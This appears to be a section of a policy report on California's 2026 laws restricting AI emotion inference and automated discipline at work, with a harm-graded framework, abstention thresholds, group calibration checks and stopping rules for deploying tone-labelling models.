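On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1883, which forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict emotional states. The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, behaviour or "communications" without a person observing them directly. Software that scans a Slack channel for anger therefore falls under this law, though it probably escapes the European ban. AB 1883 gives no start date, but the California State Assembly's legislative calendar sets 1 January 2027 for bills enacted by 2 October.

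| | EU ban on inferring emotions | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protects | Workers, job applicants and students | Employees |
| Written text alone | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Main exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, and some federal aviation, space and defence work |

The safety exception could be broad. An April 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that allowed safety tools only under certain conditions, including that they not use AI to infer emotional states. The signed version drops that condition and lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that it flags hostile staff to prevent violence, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

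A vendor could also rename its "anger" score "unprofessional tone" and claim that it describes conduct, without changing the calculation. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether scanning the messages of 1,000 employees counts as one violation or 1,000.

### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

SB 947 became law on the same day and applies from 1 July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human decisions. The signed text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as work product, personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it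 inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

The employer must also send the employee a separate written notice in plain language. It must state that the decision relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Once it is established in a legal case that a system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it followed these rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

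This is stronger than a rule that only requires a "human in the loop", because it specifies what the person must do and what happens if they can't. But the reviewer may corroborate a "hostile" label by rereading the same emails that produced it, which may add little because reviewers tend to follow biased advice. The law also doesn't define "primarily", and the duties to corroborate and to give notice apply only to discipline and dismissal, so a label that leads an employer to deny someone a promotion triggers neither. Even in promotion decisions, though, the law bans employers from using these systems to break civil rights or labour laws or to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion.

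### Grading uses by the harm of a wrong reading

Many uses remain legal, including most of what the marketplace might do with its sellers' messages. A deployer can begin by asking what would happen to a person whose message the system misread. The AI Act's high-risk category takes into account the severity and probability of a possible harm. The deployer can also ask whether the person would find out about the mistake and how easily they could undo the damage.

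| Use of the reading | If the reading is wrong | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a seller that her draft may sound angry | She ignores the warning | Allow |
| Count angry messages to plan staffing | Too many or too few staff on a shift | Allow, and correct the count for each group |
| Move a message up a moderator's queue | Extra scrutiny for a calm seller | Allow after testing, with monitoring |
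| Move a possible suicide message up a helpline's queue | A person in danger may wait longer | Allow only if a person still reads every message |
| Suspend a seller, reject an applicant or discipline an employee | Lost income and reputation | Refuse if the reading alone would decide |

The grade applies to a particular use of the software, since the same model could produce the "anger" label in every row. A label collected for staffing could also end up in a decision about suspension a year later. Any new use should therefore get a new grade, even if the organisation has used the system for years.

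A model's reading of a message can determine the outcome of a case even when a person approves the decision. One way to check is to remove the model's label from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence would still justify the decision. For example, a marketplace might suspend a seller after a model labels her message "Pick up by 6 or I sell it to someone else" as "anger". If the marketplace would not suspend her for the message alone, the decision depends on the label. If she had also threatened a buyer, the marketplace could act on the threat without the label.

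### Keeping evidence apart from interpretation

The record of a case should keep what happened separate from the model's interpretation of it. For the seller, the evidence would be her exact words, the time, and the buyer's four earlier requests for a discount. A separate field would hold the label, its score, the model version and the prompt. A reviewer can then read the evidence before seeing the interpretation, and someone else can reinterpret the evidence later.

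A label copied into other files can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose a tool labels an employee "hostile" in March and a manager copies the word into his personnel file. In September the tool labels him hostile again. SB 947 lists personnel files as possible corroboration, so a reviewer could take the March label as confirmation of the September one, although both came from the same model and perhaps from the same misreading of his dialect. Organisations should therefore keep labels out of personnel files and delete them after a fixed time.

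### Letting the system abstain

A system that must always choose between "hostile" and "not hostile" will guess on unclear messages. Allowing it to answer "unclear" avoids some of those guesses, but someone has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the chance that the label is right, *F* the harm of acting when it is wrong, and *M* the harm of failing to act when it is right. Acting does less expected harm than not acting only if

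$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose the marketplace can hold a possible threat until a moderator has read it. If delaying a harmless message does a quarter of the harm of delivering a real threat, the threshold for holding a message is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that it is a threat. The marketplace may also show the label "hostile" to a moderator who is considering a suspension. If a wrong label there does nine times the harm of a missing one, the threshold for showing it is 90%, so a single threshold would be badly wrong for at least one of the two uses.

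The formula uses the actual chance that the label is right, not the percentage shown on the dashboard. The table applies the formula to the earlier calibration example, in which a system assigned 200 labels per group, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels if the system always answers | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong labels if it answers only at 90% confidence | 2 | 18 |

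Abstaining reduces errors for both groups, but Group B goes from about twice as many wrong labels as Group A to nine times as many, because the system is overconfident about Group B. A safer rule would set the threshold high enough for the group with the worst calibration, even if the system then abstains far more often for everyone.

An abstention also should not harm the person whose message is being interpreted. If "unclear" appears in orange beside the seller's name, moderators may treat it as a mild form of "hostile". It would be better to show no label and have a moderator read the message or ask her what she meant. On a helpline, where a lack of response could be dangerous, every abstention should go to a person immediately.

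### Telling people and letting them answer

People can't contest a label they don't know about. The marketplace should tell sellers in advance that software labels their messages, and tell a seller whenever a label has contributed to a decision about her. This second notice should quote the message and state the label, because she can't respond to a general statement like "Our systems detected a violation."

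The notice under SB 947 is a good model, but it comes at the same time as the decision. Except in an emergency, the marketplace should ask the seller for her side before suspending her. The person who reviews her answer needs the authority to overturn the decision and should not be the person who proposed it.

The marketplace should also check a random sample of uncontested decisions, because a low number of appeals is not evidence that the labels are right. Some sellers will decide that an appeal isn't worth the effort, and those who expect to be misjudged may be the least likely to try.

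### Monitoring and stopping rules

A test before adoption covers one version of the model and one period's messages, so the marketplace has to keep monitoring afterwards. Suppose people label 50 random messages from each group every month, including messages that the system did not flag. If nine in ten are calm, the marketplace gets 45 calm messages per group per month. It would need a little over three months to collect the 138 required to tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 15%. The system could misjudge many people in that time, which is a good reason to start with a small trial. The marketplace should also compare abstentions and successful appeals by group.

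The organisation should write down what would end the use before it starts, when nobody has yet built a budget or a career around the system. For the marketplace, the list might be:

- Pause if the false positive rates of two groups appear to differ by more than 5 points, and end the use if a larger sample confirms the gap.
- Pause whenever the supplier changes the model, until the new version passes the same tests.
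- End the use if moderators have suspended sellers on the label alone and retraining doesn't stop it.
- End the use if the marketplace can no longer get trustworthy labels for a group that the system judges.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If there is no real gap and the marketplace tests monthly at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. An alarm should therefore trigger only a pause, which does little harm if moderators can work without the labels for a few weeks. Someone whose pay does not depend on the system should have the power to order the pause.

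### Coding negotiations for research

Suppose a university team has 400 transcripts of volunteers in simulated salary negotiations and wants to know whether threats make agreement less likely. A language model would label each sentence, and the team would publish only totals.

Miscoding a text harms no particular volunteer, so this use gets a low risk grade. Neither the EU ban nor AB 1883 appears to prohibit it, since the volunteers are not at work and the data are text. The main danger is a false finding about a group, such as that second-language speakers make more threats. To prevent this, the team should choose its model and prompts in advance, have people code a random sample from each group, and use those samples to correct each group's totals separately.

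If the model's codes vary from run to run mostly on sentences by second-language speakers, leaving out the unstable sentences would remove those speakers from the results. A person should code these sentences instead. The team could also decide beforehand to drop the model's codes for any category where its error rates differ between groups by more than 5 percentage points.

With these precautions, the team should go ahead, but the codes must not be linked to individuals. If a business school used them to grade its students as negotiators, a wrong "threat" code would lower a student's marks, and the team's original reasons for approval would no longer apply. Removing names may not be enough to prevent this, because details in a transcript can identify the speaker.

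### Flagging employees as hostile

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 1,000 of whom write in African American English (AAE), and wants to scan their email and chat and send human resources a list of hostile people. Suppose also that 2% of employees are hostile and the tool detects 80% of them. Among employees who aren't hostile, it wrongly flags 15% of those who write in AAE and 5% of the rest.

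The list would include 748 employees, 588 of them wrongly. A flag would be correct 25% of the time for most employees and 10% of the time for those who write in AAE. Even if human resources only invited the people on the list to talk, several hundred employees would have to explain hostility they had not shown.

The tool would also flag people with good reason to be angry, since someone who complains about unpaid overtime or racist remarks may well write an angry email. SB 947 forbids employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. Even without intending this, an employer might end up with a list full of people who had complained.

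In California, the company would have to argue that "hostile" is not an emotional state or that the safety exception applies. In the EU, a version that used voices would be illegal without a medical or safety reason, and a text-only version would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements starting in December 2027.

The company should refuse this use even where it is legal. The model's reading alone would put a person on the list, the harm is serious, and there is no independent evidence to check the reading against until an investigation has begun. If the company is worried about bullying, it can make reporting easier and safer. When somebody reports a message, an investigator can read the whole thread and hear from both people. A language model could help put a long thread in order without labelling anyone in it.

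### What strict rules would cost

Employers object that rules like these take away useful tools. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) calls AB 1883 a severe restraint on safety and management technology and says SB 947 burdens low-risk uses. Its examples for AB 1883, productivity monitoring and control of access to worksites, do not require inferring emotions, so the signed law should still allow most such uses.

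A stronger version of the objection is that restrictions could keep useful systems from people they would help. Some victims of bullying never report it, and a scan of messages might find them. Models can also recognise a writer's emotions better than strangers do, so refusing to use them may mean people are judged less accurately. A small charity's helpline might benefit from a system that finds urgent messages faster, but the charity may be unable to pay for labelled samples from each group.

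Matching the requirements to the potential harm partly addresses this concern, because uses that can do little harm face few requirements. In the other cases, most of the benefit comes from having a person look at a message sooner, and the rules allow that use after testing. Several small charities could share the cost of one test, although each would still need to check the system on some of its own messages.

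The comparison with human judges is a reason to hold people to the same standard. A moderator who suspends a seller because her message "sounds angry" is also relying only on an interpretation of her tone, and may make more errors than the model. The marketplace should forbid that too, and require evidence of something the seller did, whether a person or a model makes the decision.

The company that refuses to scan its staff's messages will miss some bullying that nobody reports. But on the invented figures above, finding 160 hostile employees would mean wrongly accusing 588 others, and AAE speakers would make up a far larger share of the accused than of the workforce. If a tool were tested on each group and raised far fewer false flags, the company should reconsider it for a use where a flag only prompts someone to offer help.
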